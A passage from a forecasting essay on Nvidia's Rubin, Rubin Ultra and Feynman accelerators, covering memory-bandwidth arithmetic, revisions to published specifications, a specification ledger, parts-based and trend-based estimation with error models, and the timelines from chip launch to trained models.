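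The same formula exposes errors in published figures. Patel and colleagues' article on the 2025 keynote lists 20.5 TB/s at 6.4 Gb/s per pin, but eight stacks at that speed give 13.1 TB/s, and 20.5 TB/s needs 10 Gb/s. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* says Nvidia reduced the pin speed from 11.7 to 9.6 Gb/s, which would mean 24.0 and 19.7 TB/s. Those don't match Nvidia's totals, but the speeds in ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink*, 10.75 and 9.375 Gb/s, do. Hardwareluxx may have reported the speeds Nvidia asked of its suppliers, which could be higher than the speeds at which it runs the memory.

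AMD's MI455X reaches a higher bandwidth without memory faster than the standard, because its 12 stacks provide 23.3 TB/s at about 7.6 Gb/s per pin. When AMD launched its Helios rack in July 2026, it claimed 6% more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's rack. TechRadar calculated that Nvidia's edit raised that lead to about 19%. One pair of chips is too little evidence for a general rule, but it seems sensible to put more uncertainty on a figure that depends on suppliers beating a standard.

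A lower specification can also mean more chips. IT Home's *英伟达下调 Rubin GPU 系统 HBM 与 NVLink 带宽，网络带宽提升*, which compared Nvidia's documents from June and October 2026, points out that more of suppliers' HBM4 will now be good enough for Rubin. A forecaster who lowers the estimated speed of each package may therefore have reason to raise the estimated number of packages.

"Rubin" also covers more than one specification. Nvidia sells an eight-package server board, the HGX Rubin NVL8, with a total of 2 TB of HBM4 and 130 TB/s of bandwidth. Each package therefore has 250 GB and 16.25 TB/s, which is 15% less bandwidth than in the rack version. TechRadar found that Nvidia's table for the board still listed 288 GB and 22 TB/s per GPU, which does not match the totals beside it.

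### Power, and figures for a whole data center

Nvidia's product page gives no wattage for a Rubin package. Patel and colleagues estimated 1.8 kW in March 2025, and Tom's Hardware, citing an unofficial source, later reported an increase to 2.3 kW. Nvidia does publish a figure of 40,000 packages for a 100 MW data center. That is 2.5 kW per package, including its share of the power for CPUs, networking and whatever else the 100 MW covers.

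At that ratio, a gigawatt supports 800,000 dies, 38% more than the 580,000 Nesov assumes. That difference is larger than the much-discussed change in memory bandwidth. Nvidia's figure is for a large site using its own DSX platform and MaxLPS feature, and the company benefits from showing as many chips per megawatt as possible. Some operators may not achieve the same density.

Nvidia has also begun to present specifications for a whole 100 MW site. At the Hot Chips 2026 conference, according to ServeTheHome, it gave totals of 2 zettaFLOP/s (2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s) for FP4 inference, 11 PB of HBM4 and 800 PB/s of memory bandwidth. Dividing the compute total by 40,000 packages gives exactly 50 petaFLOP/s per package. The same division gives 275 GB of memory and 20 TB/s of bandwidth, neither of which matches the package specification, because Nvidia rounded the totals. When a vendor gives figures for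 both the site and a smaller unit, those for the smallest unit are better to use.

### Rubin Ultra's unsettled specification

Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Nvidia planned to fit 1 TB of memory into each Rubin Ultra package by using 16 stacks of HBM4E, each with 16 layers of 4 GB. In March 2026 Nvidia again presented a four-die package with 1 TB. heise online noted in *Kyber Rack* (2026) that covers hid the chip positions on the boards Huang showed, and presumed that no finished samples existed yet.

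Later reports describe a smaller product. In June, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a claim that Nvidia had dropped the four-die package because of manufacturing concerns. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* summarized a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Nvidia was testing versions with 192 GB or 256 GB of memory, with fewer than 16 stacks, and with HBM4 instead of HBM4E. The stated reason was a shortage of HBM. Nvidia has not confirmed any of this, and companies often test designs they never sell.

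The package specification can change a forecast substantially. A Kyber rack with 144 packages would have 147 TB of HBM on the announced specification, but only 28 TB, less than a fifth as much, with 192 GB per package. Each Rubin Ultra package would then have less memory than an ordinary Rubin package. With two dies per package, the rack would also have 288 dies instead of 576, and the name NVL144 would refer to yet another machine.

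Nesov's 770 GB lies between these cases. Sixteen stacks would hold that much if each had 12 layers instead of 16 layers, although Nvidia has not announced a change in stack height. The published bandwidth of 4.6 PB/s, from 2025, is also out of date. It is based on 2 TB/s per stack, about JEDEC's standard rate for HBM4, but Rubin's stacks already run at 2.4 TB/s.

### A specification ledger

A specification ledger is a table that records each figure's value, status, source and date, along with any earlier value it replaced. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical blog post, recorded the status of figures by labeling them as specifications, Nvidia's claims or the author's own hypotheses. It labeled Rubin's 2.74-fold gain in memory bandwidth over Blackwell as a specification, which was correct in January 2026, but the gain has been 2.4-fold since the September edit. A later reader could not tell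 from the label alone that the figure had changed, so the ledger also needs the date and any superseded value.

| Quantity | Value | Status | Source | Date | Superseded values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, HBM bandwidth per package in the rack version | 19.2 TB/s | Announced | NVIDIA's product page | September 2026 | 22 TB/s (January 2026), 20.5 (September 2025), 13 (March 2025) |
| Rubin, dense FP8 speed per package | 17.5 petaFLOP/s | Announced | NVIDIA's product page | Checked November 2026 | About 16.7 (March 2025, from the rack total) |
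| Rubin, site power per package | 2.5 kW | Inferred: 100 MW ÷ 40,000 | NVIDIA's product page | Checked November 2026 | None |
| Rubin Ultra, HBM per package | 1 TB of HBM4E | Announced | heise online, from Nvidia's keynote | March 2026 | None |
| Rubin Ultra, HBM per package | 192 or 256 GB in test designs | Reported by third parties | Tom's Hardware, from The Information | August 2026 | None |

Rubin's bandwidth is still labeled "announced" even though the chip is shipping. It should be labeled "measured" only when someone outside Nvidia publishes a test, and the new row should state what the test ran. An inferred value should include its calculation so that a reader can redo it if Nvidia changes an input.

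Rubin Ultra's memory has two rows because a press report does not replace the vendor's figure. If the forecaster overwrote 1 TB with 192 GB, nobody could later see that the two sources disagreed or check which was right. If Nvidia published a new figure, it would replace the old one, which would move to the last column.

The forecaster should also save a dated copy of every page in the ledger. Nvidia changed Rubin's bandwidth without an announcement, and at least six weeks passed before anyone reported it. IT Home could find the change only because a third party had kept the June version.

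### What each kind of source knows

Nvidia knows its own designs and contracts better than anyone else, but it publishes specifications partly to influence other companies. Patel and colleagues think Nvidia revealed the Kyber rack early so that suppliers and data-center builders could prepare. Nvidia also raised its memory bandwidth target while AMD was preparing a competing chip, before memory makers had shown they could meet it. A vendor's early figure is therefore often a goal, and the vendor has an interest in setting it high.

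Nvidia's replies to reporters need close reading too. In January 2026, after the research firm TrendForce had reported that Nvidia's demands were forcing memory makers to redesign their products, an Nvidia spokesperson said the suppliers "remain on track for production shipments" but did not mention speed. When reports of a Kyber delay appeared in July, Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that its roadmap was intact. Shilov (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* that Huang had promised large volumes of Rubin without addressing the delay.

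JEDEC standards set out what the memory industry has agreed on, but they don't specify a particular product's final speed. They are a useful reference point because they don't depend on one vendor's marketing, although companies that sell memory and chips help write them. A standard is not an upper limit, since vendors can exceed it, as Nvidia did with Rubin.

Supply-chain analysts hear from the companies that make the parts. While Nvidia was still advertising 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth for Rubin, SemiAnalysis expected the first shipments to be closer to 20 because suppliers were struggling. That estimate was 4% above the final figure, while Nvidia's was 15% above. TrendForce had warned as early as September 2025 that Nvidia might abandon the faster memory. But analysts sell subscriptions, which gives them a reason to publish striking claims early, and they rarely name their sources. The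 Rubin bandwidth estimate is also only one success. SemiAnalysis was wrong about dense FP4 speed, and its claim of a Kyber delay is still disputed.

Rumors on social media are even harder to weigh. In February 2026, TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumor* relayed a post saying that Nvidia had lowered its speed requirement. Nvidia's page changed seven months later. The post called the claim a rumor and gave no number, so a forecaster could have used it to widen the range but not to choose a new value.

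News sites find changes that vendors don't announce, but they also introduce errors. Tom's Hardware's report on the 2025 keynote listed the Rubin rack at 3.6 petaFLOP/s, a thousandth of the correct 3.6 exaFLOP/s. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* attributes the gain to "8-Hi" memory, which means stacks of eight layers, but Rubin has eight stacks of 12 layers. Sites also repeat outdated figures. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware still listed Rubin's NVLink bandwidth as 3.6 TB/s, two months after Nvidia had cut it to 3 TB/s.

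Several articles may rest on a single observation. TrendForce's *GTC 2025* (2025) cites the Taiwanese site TechNews, which cites Tom's Hardware, which reported on Nvidia's keynote. The TrendForce article repeats that a rack could hold up to 576 GPUs, counting each die as a GPU. A forecaster who found the number on all three sites would have one source, the keynote, and should enter the number in the ledger once.

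## Estimating specifications nobody has published

A forecast for 2029 needs specifications for Nvidia's Feynman chip, but when Jensen Huang presented the company's updated roadmap in March 2026, he said little more about the chip itself than "Feynman has a new GPU, of course", as Tom's Hardware reported. A forecaster can estimate the specifications in two ways. The parts method estimates the components (manufacturing process, dies, memory stacks, power) and calculates the specification from them. The trend method measures how fast earlier chips improved and extrapolates from that rate. Both methods should produce a placeholder specification, which is a probability distribution used until the maker publishes a figure.

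### Building the chip from its parts

The parts method works best for memory, where the arithmetic is exact once the inputs are known. The bandwidth formula used for Rubin applies to any package if the forecaster replaces 2,048 with the right number of pins per stack. The formula for capacity is:

capacity per package = dies × stacks per die × layers per stack × gigabytes per layer

Computing speed has no such formula. The nearest equivalent is power per die times FLOP/s per watt, and FLOP/s per watt depends on the manufacturing process and on how the designers allocate the chip's area.

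At the standard's pin speed, Rubin's eight memory stacks would deliver 15% less bandwidth than Nvidia now lists. Nvidia's own first figure was 32% below the current one, so a forecaster who knew only the number of stacks and the industry standard would have come closer than Nvidia did.

Nesov uses the parts method for Feynman. The table gives his figures, the status of each, and what Nvidia had said by the end of its March 2026 conference.

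| Figure | Nesov's value | Status | Nvidia in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release year | 2028 | Announced | 2028 |
| Largest scale-up system | Eight Kyber racks | Announced | Eight Kyber racks, 1,152 packages |
| Compute dies per rack | 576 | Assumed | Stacked dies, no number |
| Manufacturing process | TSMC's A16 | Reported by third parties | No figure |
| Memory per die, first year | Two 16-layer stacks of HBM4E | Assumed | "Custom" HBM, no number of stacks |
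| Speed per pin, first year | 16 Gb/s | Assumed | No figure |
| Bandwidth per stack, first year | 4.1 TB/s | Inferred from the assumed pin speed | No figure |
| Memory type, second year | HBM5 with 4,096 pins | Assumed | No second-year Feynman on the roadmap |
| Speed per pin, second year | 11 Gb/s | Inferred from Rubin | No figure |
| Bandwidth per stack, second year | 5.6 TB/s | Inferred from the two rows above | No figure |
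| FP8 speed per die | 14 petaFLOP/s | Assumed | No figure |
| Power | 30% above Rubin | Assumed | No figure |

Nothing here contradicts Nvidia, but Nvidia had announced only two of the table's twelve figures, and one of those is uncertain. Patel and colleagues describe the eight-rack system as years away and the roadmap as highly likely to shift. They also found that Nvidia had given two different accounts of the system. A company blog post describes optical links between the racks, while Huang told financial analysts that the system would be "all CPO", meaning that optics built into the chip packages would replace copper inside the racks too.

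### Why Nesov went above the memory standard

HBM5 will probably have 4,096 pins per stack, twice as many as HBM4. Nesov notes that it might start at 8 Gb/s per pin, which would give 4.1 TB/s per stack, the same as he expects from HBM4E at 16 Gb/s per pin.

He uses 11 Gb/s instead because Nvidia was then advertising a bandwidth for Rubin that required about 10.8 Gb/s, 35% more than the HBM4 standard. If Nvidia pushed its suppliers that far past one standard, it may do the same with the next.

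Nvidia's September cut weakened the argument by leaving Rubin at 9.4 Gb/s, only 17% above the standard. The same margin on HBM5 would give 4.8 TB/s per stack, 15% less than Nesov's figure. AMD's MI455X is slightly below the standard, so a range of 8 to 11 Gb/s fits the evidence better than 11 alone.

The 16 Gb/s assumed for first-year Feynman is bolder, since it is 71% faster per pin than Rubin's memory. Nesov makes it conditional on HBM4E reaching that speed reliably by 2028. He warns that memory makers' samples are weak evidence of this, because a maker can pick out a few fast stacks to show customers long before it can produce them in quantity. He therefore allows for 14 Gb/s as well as 16 for Rubin Ultra.

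### Checking the parts against each other

Multiplying out an assumption can expose a problem with it. Nesov assumes two memory stacks per Feynman die, compared with four per Rubin or Rubin Ultra die. If a Feynman package has four dies, as his 576 dies per rack imply, it would hold 512 GB and read it at 33 TB/s. His figures for a Rubin Ultra package are 768 GB and about 58 to 64 TB/s. Feynman would thus have less memory and about half the memory bandwidth of the chip it replaces. Tom's Hardware instead expects custom HBM to raise capacity beyond 1 TB per package.

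Nesov doesn't explain why he assumes two stacks. He may have been accounting for the die stacking that Nvidia announced, since two compute dies stacked on each other have only one die's worth of edge along which to place memory. Or he may have wanted a cautious figure. The choice doesn't affect his forecast of model size, because his Feynman systems have more than enough memory even with two stacks. A forecaster who used the same figure to estimate how fast Feynman produces text could be wrong by a factor of two.

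The ratio of computing speed to memory bandwidth is another check, since designers try to keep the two in balance. A Blackwell die can do about 625 FP8 operations for every byte it reads from memory, and a Rubin die about 910. Nesov's first-year Feynman would do about 1,700, a much bigger jump than the one from Blackwell to Rubin. With four memory stacks per die, it would do about 850. This doesn't prove which estimate is right, but it is a reason to give four stacks a good share of the probability.

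Nesov's estimate of computing speed is also cautious. Fourteen petaFLOP/s is 1.6 times Rubin's speed per die, which with 30% more power gives 23% more computation per watt after two years. He calls the estimate a guess based on the move from TSMC's N3P process to A16. The chip designers could add to the gain from the process, as they did with Rubin, where FP8 is 4.4 times as fast as BF16, compared with twice as fast in earlier chips.

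### Extending a measured trend

The trend method doesn't require knowing a chip's parts, so it is the only option for a chip that has no name yet. Epoch AI publishes most of the growth rates that forecasters use. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, estimates that computing speed per chip has grown about 1.6x a year since 2015 and that performance per dollar has doubled every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. A separate Epoch AI analysis of chips bought from 2023 to 2025 finds that performance per dollar grew faster, at 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

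For energy efficiency, the November overview gives a growth rate of 40% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years, but growth of 40% a year means doubling in about two years. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) also gives two years, so the 2.7-year figure is probably left over from an older analysis.

Memory bandwidth has the weakest data. The only growth rate for bandwidth per chip comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which found a doubling about every four years across 47 chips. The fastest of those chips was the H100, from 2022.

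| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s per chip | 60% | 1.5 years | Since 2015 |
| Performance per dollar, chips bought | 49% | 1.7 years | 2023–2025 |
| Performance per dollar, chip generations | 32% | 2.5 years | Since the early 2010s |
| FLOP/s per watt | 40% | 2 years | Leading chips, to 2024 |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 19% | 4 years (range 3 to 5) | 47 chips, up to the H100 |

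Each growth rate applies only to the quantity it measures. Epoch AI also reports that the total memory bandwidth of all AI chips shipped is growing 4.0 to 4.5x a year, but most of that growth comes from selling more chips. Applying even the lower rate to a single Rubin package would give it 4.9 PB/s by 2030, more than Nvidia announced for a whole rack of Rubin Ultra.

The number format can change the answer just as much. Epoch AI measured energy efficiency with 16-bit numbers. By Nesov's estimates of rack power, Rubin does about 2.2 times as much FP8 computation per watt as Blackwell, but almost no more in BF16. The 40% rate would have slightly underestimated Rubin's FP8 efficiency and overestimated its BF16 efficiency by a factor of two.

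Chip makers also can't repeat the gains they got from shorter number formats. According to Epoch AI's overview, common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to go lower, and each halving roughly doubles a chip's speed. Going from 32 bits to 4 therefore makes a chip about eight times faster. Growth of 1.6x a year compounds to a factor of 110 over ten years. If that includes the whole factor of eight, the remaining growth was only about 1.3x a year. This is a worst case, but it is a reason to lower the rate for chips after Feynman. The 49% growth in performance per dollar avoids the problem, because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits before comparing.

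A short record can be misleading too. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as customers switched to Blackwell. A forecast based on either period alone would have been badly wrong about the other. Hardware improves in steps, so a trend should cover at least two full generations.

Nesov's estimate for Feynman is about 25% above the trend in computing speed. The trend gives a 2.6-fold increase between 2026 and 2028, which would bring a Feynman package to 45 petaFLOP/s in FP8. Nesov's estimate is 14 petaFLOP/s per die, or 56 for a package of four. The package is the right unit for this comparison because Epoch AI counts a two-die Blackwell package as one chip. If "chip" meant a single die, the trend would give 22 petaFLOP/s, and Nesov's 14 would look low.

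### Farmer and Lafond's test of trend forecasts

You can't tell from a growth rate alone how wrong the forecast may be. Farmer and Lafond (2015) measured forecast errors in *How predictable is technological progress?*. They collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and polystyrene, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

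They then tested the method by hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data available at a past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. Each forecast used six years of costs, which give five yearly changes. They made forecasts from every possible starting year, up to 20 years ahead, for a total of 6,391.

Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a constant amount *μ*, the drift, plus a random shock whose typical size is *K*. Shocks are permanent, so a technology that falls behind its trend line does not tend to catch up. The forecast starts from the latest value and applies the average past change. Its expected squared error is

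*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*),

where *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly changes in the data. The first term is the accumulation of future shocks. The second comes from having estimated the drift from a limited record, and it grows faster because a mistake in the growth rate repeats every year. The two are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. With five years of data the bracket is 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 30 for one ten years ahead. (If the forecaster also estimates *K* from the same few years, the expected error is larger by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3).)

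Actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. The reason is that shocks tend to come in runs, with a good year more likely to follow another good year. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter *θ* for this and found that 0.63 matched the errors at nearly all horizons. The variance then becomes

*K*² × [(1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*²)(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*) − 2*θ*] ÷ (1 + *θ*²).

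Longer records also gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 years, which is a reason not to use only the latest generation or two of chips. Technologies that improve faster are less predictable. The typical shock, *K*, was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in the logarithm of cost. For transistors, that logarithm fell by 0.50 a year and *K* was 0.24. For DRAM, ordinary computer memory, *K* was 0.38.

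The paper is a limited guide to chip specifications because it covers costs, while bandwidth per package is a design choice. Farmer and Lafond also used each technology's full history to decide whether it was improving, so they left out technologies that a forecaster at the time might have expected to improve. This probably makes trends look somewhat more reliable than they are. Even for the technologies they kept, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to overestimate progress.

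Some forecasters prefer Wright's law, which relates cost to the total number of units produced instead of to time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared it with time-based forecasts on historical data and found it only slightly more accurate. The two methods' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so a forecaster learns little from getting the same answer with both.

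### Combining the methods

The parts method is stronger when a maker has announced some of the design and suppliers are already developing the components. For Feynman, a forecaster knows the year and the general design of the memory and racks, and can make an educated guess about the manufacturing process. For a chip due in 2030, nearly every input would be a guess, whereas the trend method at least includes the average effect of past inventions that nobody predicted. The weights below are illustrative.

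| Method | Feynman, 2028 | Unnamed accelerator, 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | 70% | 30% |
| Trend | 20% | 55% |
| Change of design | 10% | 15% |

These are the probabilities of choosing each distribution, so a simulation of the 2030 chip would draw its value from the trend estimate in 55% of trials. Averaging the medians would hide any disagreement between the methods.

Both methods also need limits, because an extrapolated trend can exceed what anyone can build. For computing speed, one limit is the lack of number formats shorter than 4 bits. For links between chips, Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia has been unable to double the speed of its electrical connections again, from 224 to 448 Gb/s per lane. Memory bandwidth depends on how many stacks fit in a package and how fast each can run. Epoch AI describes HBM supply as perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late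 2025, and a shortage gives chip makers a reason to use fewer stacks than would fit.

The last row of the table covers designs to which neither method applies. For example, Nvidia paid Groq, a maker of inference chips, $20 billion to license its technology and hired most of its staff. Less than four months after announcing the deal, Nvidia showed a Groq chip working alongside Rubin. Instead of HBM, the chip uses 500 MB of SRAM, a much faster memory built into the processor, and it can take over the part of a model that contains the experts. At the same time, Nvidia dropped Rubin CPX, another planned processor, from its roadmap. A 2025 forecast that extended HBM trends would have missed both changes.

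SRAM alone won't replace HBM for the largest models. A rack of 256 Groq chips holds 128 GB of SRAM, so the weights of Nesov's 650-trillion-parameter model would fill about 2,500 racks. The version of the Groq chip planned for Feynman is more relevant because, according to Patel and colleagues, it will have DRAM bonded directly onto the processor. If that design spread to Nvidia's main accelerators, their bandwidth could rise well above what HBM allows. But moving work to separate chips could also lead to lower GPU bandwidth, since the GPU would need less of its own.

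### A placeholder for memory bandwidth in 2030

Suppose a forecast needs the memory bandwidth of a still unnamed accelerator, the leading Nvidia package that first ships in 2030. The numbers below are illustrative judgements, except where a source is cited.

The parts estimate assumes HBM5 with 4,096 pins per stack. The middle case is 12 stacks at 10 Gb/s per pin, which gives 61 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The low case is eight stacks, as in Rubin, at 8 Gb/s per pin, which gives 33 TB/s. The high case is 16 stacks, as Nvidia announced for Rubin Ultra, at 14 Gb/s per pin, which gives 115 TB/s. The low and high cases are the ends of an 80% interval.

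The trend estimate extrapolates from the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's recent packages. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 3.35 TB/s for the H100 and 8 TB/s for the B200. Epoch AI dates those chips to 2022 and 2024. Rubin has 19.2 TB/s in 2026. Bandwidth therefore grew about 2.4-fold every two years, or 55% a year. At that rate, the 2030 package would have about 110 TB/s.

There are two reasons to lower this number. First, much of the growth came from Nvidia's move from one die per package to two, which it may not repeat at the same pace. Bandwidth per die grew only 30% a year. Second, Epoch AI's older rate, a doubling every four years, gives just 38 TB/s. That rate deserves some weight because Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts based on longer records are more accurate. The midpoint of 38 and 110 on a logarithmic scale is 65 TB/s.

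The two recent steps are also useless for estimating the error, because they are so nearly equal that a *K* calculated from them would give an interval of a percent or two on either side of the forecast. Borrowing *K* from other technologies is safer. Growth from 19.2 to 65 TB/s in four years is 0.305 a year on the logarithmic scale, and Farmer and Lafond's relationship then gives a *K* of 0.25, close to their figure for transistors. With four years of data, a four-year horizon and *θ* at 0.63, the standard deviation of the forecast is 0.88. The 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations each way, a factor of 3.1, so it runs from 21 to 202 TB/s. DRAM's *K* would widen the factor to 5.6, but DRAM prices swing with shortages and gluts, and a chip's bandwidth does not.

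The upper end is more than HBM is likely to deliver. Sixteen stacks with 4,096 pins each, at the 16 Gb/s that Nesov expects of HBM4E, would provide 131 TB/s. The placeholder caps the parts and trend estimates there, setting any higher draw to 131 TB/s. The cap doesn't apply to the estimate for a change of design, which has the same median as the trend estimate but an 80% interval extending a factor of five either side of it.

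| Component | Weight | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | 30% | 33 TB/s | 61 TB/s | 115 TB/s |
| Trend, with the cap | 55% | 21 TB/s | 65 TB/s | 131 TB/s |
| Change of design | 15% | 13 TB/s | 65 TB/s | 325 TB/s |
| Placeholder specification | 100% | 23 TB/s | 63 TB/s | 131 TB/s |

The placeholder therefore has a median of 63 TB/s per package and an 80% interval of 23 to 131 TB/s. The low end would mean growth of less than 5% a year from Rubin, which could happen if HBM stays scarce and Nvidia spreads it over more packages. The high end would mean growth of about 62% a year, slightly faster than the recent pace. About 4% of the probability lies above the cap, all of it from scenarios in which the design changes.

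The choice of growth rate matters more than any other judgement here. Using only the recent rate would raise the median to about 81 TB/s, and using only Epoch AI's older rate would lower it to about 50 TB/s. The entry in the specification ledger should have the status "assumed" and include the date, the weights and both growth rates, so that a later reader can change one of them without starting again.

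## Forecasting when the hardware arrives

Four intervals separate the announcement of a chip from the release of a model trained on it. Each has its own causes of delay, such as a design flaw before the first shipment or a memory shortage before volume shipments, so a forecaster should estimate each interval's length separately.

| Interval | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to first production shipments | 7 months, from March 2022 | 7 to 10 months, from March 2024 | 7 to 10 months, from January 2026 |
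| First shipments to volume | At least 9 months | Same quarter, with $11 billion of revenue | Same quarter, with nearly $20 billion of revenue |
| Delivery to a working cluster | 4 months for xAI's first 100,000 chips | About 2 months at the largest cloud companies | About 1 month at the largest cloud companies |
| Working cluster to released model | About 5 months for xAI's Grok 3 | Start dates not public | No model yet |

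The Hopper figures and most of the Blackwell ones come from company announcements. Observer reports that Huang presented the finished Rubin system in January 2026. Tom's Hardware reports Nvidia's claim that its largest cloud customers put Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell took.

"Launch" in the first row means the event at which Nvidia presented the finished product, and the interval is nearly the same for all three generations. Rubin's interval would be more than two years if counted from the first mention of its name, because Nvidia now publishes names much earlier than it used to. Based on the interval from launch, Nvidia would probably have to launch Feynman by about May 2028 to ship it by the end of that year. If Nvidia's spring conference that year passes without full specifications for Feynman, a delay becomes much more likely.

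Hopper reached high volume slowly, partly because few customers wanted large numbers of chips before ChatGPT appeared. Nvidia's whole data-center business first passed $10 billion in quarterly revenue in mid-2023, nine months after the H100 began shipping. Blackwell and Rubin each passed $10 billion in their first quarter.

Nvidia can also record revenue before the racks are working, since server makers still have to assemble and test them. Nvidia says it began volume shipments of Rubin in its third quarter, which ended in October. ASUS (2026), one of the server makers, announced in mid-November that it was increasing its volume shipments during the fourth quarter.

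One month is a short time to get a system working, and probably applies to the first racks at experienced customers. In a press release on prefabricated data centers, NVIDIA says deployment at a prepared site usually takes six months, and claims that factory-built containers will cut this to as little as 14 days starting in early 2027. Rubin also reuses Blackwell's rack design, so operators already knew how to power and cool it. A new rack design would probably take longer. None of these figures includes the time to build the site and bring power to it.

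Grok 3 is a useful case for the last interval because it used one of the largest H100 clusters of its time. xAI released it in February 2025, about 28 months after the first H100 systems shipped. Adding 28 months to Rubin's first shipments gives a date around the end of 2028 or the start of 2029, which matches Nesov's estimate that the largest models trained on Rubin will come out in 2029. Smaller models can arrive sooner. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI said it had trained on Blackwell racks, came out 12 to 15 months after Blackwell's first production shipments.

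### Testing the one-year assumption

Nesov assumes that enough systems exist about a year after a chip's release. Blackwell's shipments support this assumption. In October 2025 Huang said that Nvidia had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs in less than four full quarters of production, counting each of the two dies in a package as a GPU. That would fill about 42,000 racks of 72 packages. By Huang's count, Nvidia sold four million Hopper GPUs over that generation's whole life.

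Rubin's first quarter allows a rough test of the same assumption. Suppose a Rubin rack costs $4 million and all of the revenue came from racks. Nvidia would have sold about 5,000 racks, which need 1.25 GW at Nesov's 250 kW each. Four quarters at that pace would add up to 5 GW of racks, as much as Nesov assigns to a single training run, but all of Nvidia's customers would have to share them. Sales would have to grow several times over in 2027 for one company to have 5 GW of Rubin within a year.

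Nesov's training estimate doesn't need them to, because he puts that run at the end of 2028, more than two years after the first shipments. Total supply looks sufficient by then. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* cites a Fubon Research estimate that Nvidia will supply 12.4 million data-center GPUs in 2028, up from 8.2 million in 2026, counting each package as one GPU. Nesov's run would use about 1.45 million packages, equal to 12% of the supply estimated for 2028.

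The assumption is less safe for a company that orders late. According to eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays*, relaying a report in the Taiwanese newspaper China Times, new orders for the B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, faced a wait of 26 to 40 weeks in November 2026. Nvidia had been selling Blackwell Ultra for more than a year by then. Orders already in progress were arriving normally, so the delay depends on a customer's place in the queue. The largest AI companies and their cloud partners usually order early.

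The assumption matters most for Feynman, because Nesov expects companies to serve the 2029 model on it. Nvidia has said only that Feynman will ship in 2028. With a year's wait after shipping, enough systems may exist by January 2029 if it ships in January, but not until December 2029 if it ships in December.

### The Kyber rack

Nvidia's current rack design, Oberon, connects 72 packages with copper cables. The Kyber rack would connect 144 Rubin Ultra packages through a midplane, a single large circuit board between the compute trays and the switches. Huang held up the board on stage in March 2026, and Nvidia scheduled the rack for 2027 in its roadmap.

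On 5 July, SemiAnalysis posted that Nvidia's Kyber rack had slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028. The firm wrote that the midplane "remains challenging from a manufacturability standpoint" (quoted in The News International, *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*). Nvidia had planned the rack for the second half of 2027, so a delay of that length would move it to the second half of 2028, close to Feynman.

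The board is hard to make because every link between GPUs in the rack runs through it. James describes it as almost a square meter in area, with 78 layers and copper lines no more than 25 micrometers apart. Replacing it with cables would take more than 20,000 of them. Good server motherboards have 15 to 20 layers. A later article, Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX develops its own 'Kessel' rack-scale system featuring 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs*, gives 156 layers, exactly twice James's figure, so either the design changed or one of the articles counted differently.

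A defect in an inner layer can ruin the whole board, so each added layer raises the cost of each working board. If each layer has probability *p* of being free of defects, independently of the others, a board with *n* layers works with probability *pⁿ*. If *p* were 99%, for example, 82% of 20-layer boards would work, but only 46% of 78-layer boards and 21% of 156-layer boards.

SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had canceled its fallback, NVL72x2, which would have matched Kyber's 144 packages by joining two back-to-back Oberon racks with copper links. The cancellation came after Nvidia's largest customers objected to the awkward layout and to running two cabinets as one machine. The eight-rack NVL576 was likely to slip as well or to ship only in small numbers. If all this is right, the largest Rubin Ultra scale-up system in 2027 will have 72 packages, no more than today's Rubin rack.

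Nvidia told Tom's Hardware on 6 July, "Our roadmap is intact", and gave no details when the reporters asked again. James points out that this could mean the original roadmap or one that Nvidia had already changed.

The November results did not settle the matter. In Nvidia's release, interim chief executive Colette Kress said that "our roadmap is on track". Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, gives the schedule as Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. Both statements would be true if Rubin Ultra shipped on time in Oberon racks and Kyber came a year late. Nvidia had already planned to offer both racks, as Hardwareluxx's *Feynman mit GPU-Stacking, C-HBM4 und Rosa-CPU* explained in March. "Will Rubin Ultra ship in 2027?" and "Will Kyber ship in 2027?" are therefore separate questions, and the first deserves a much higher probability.

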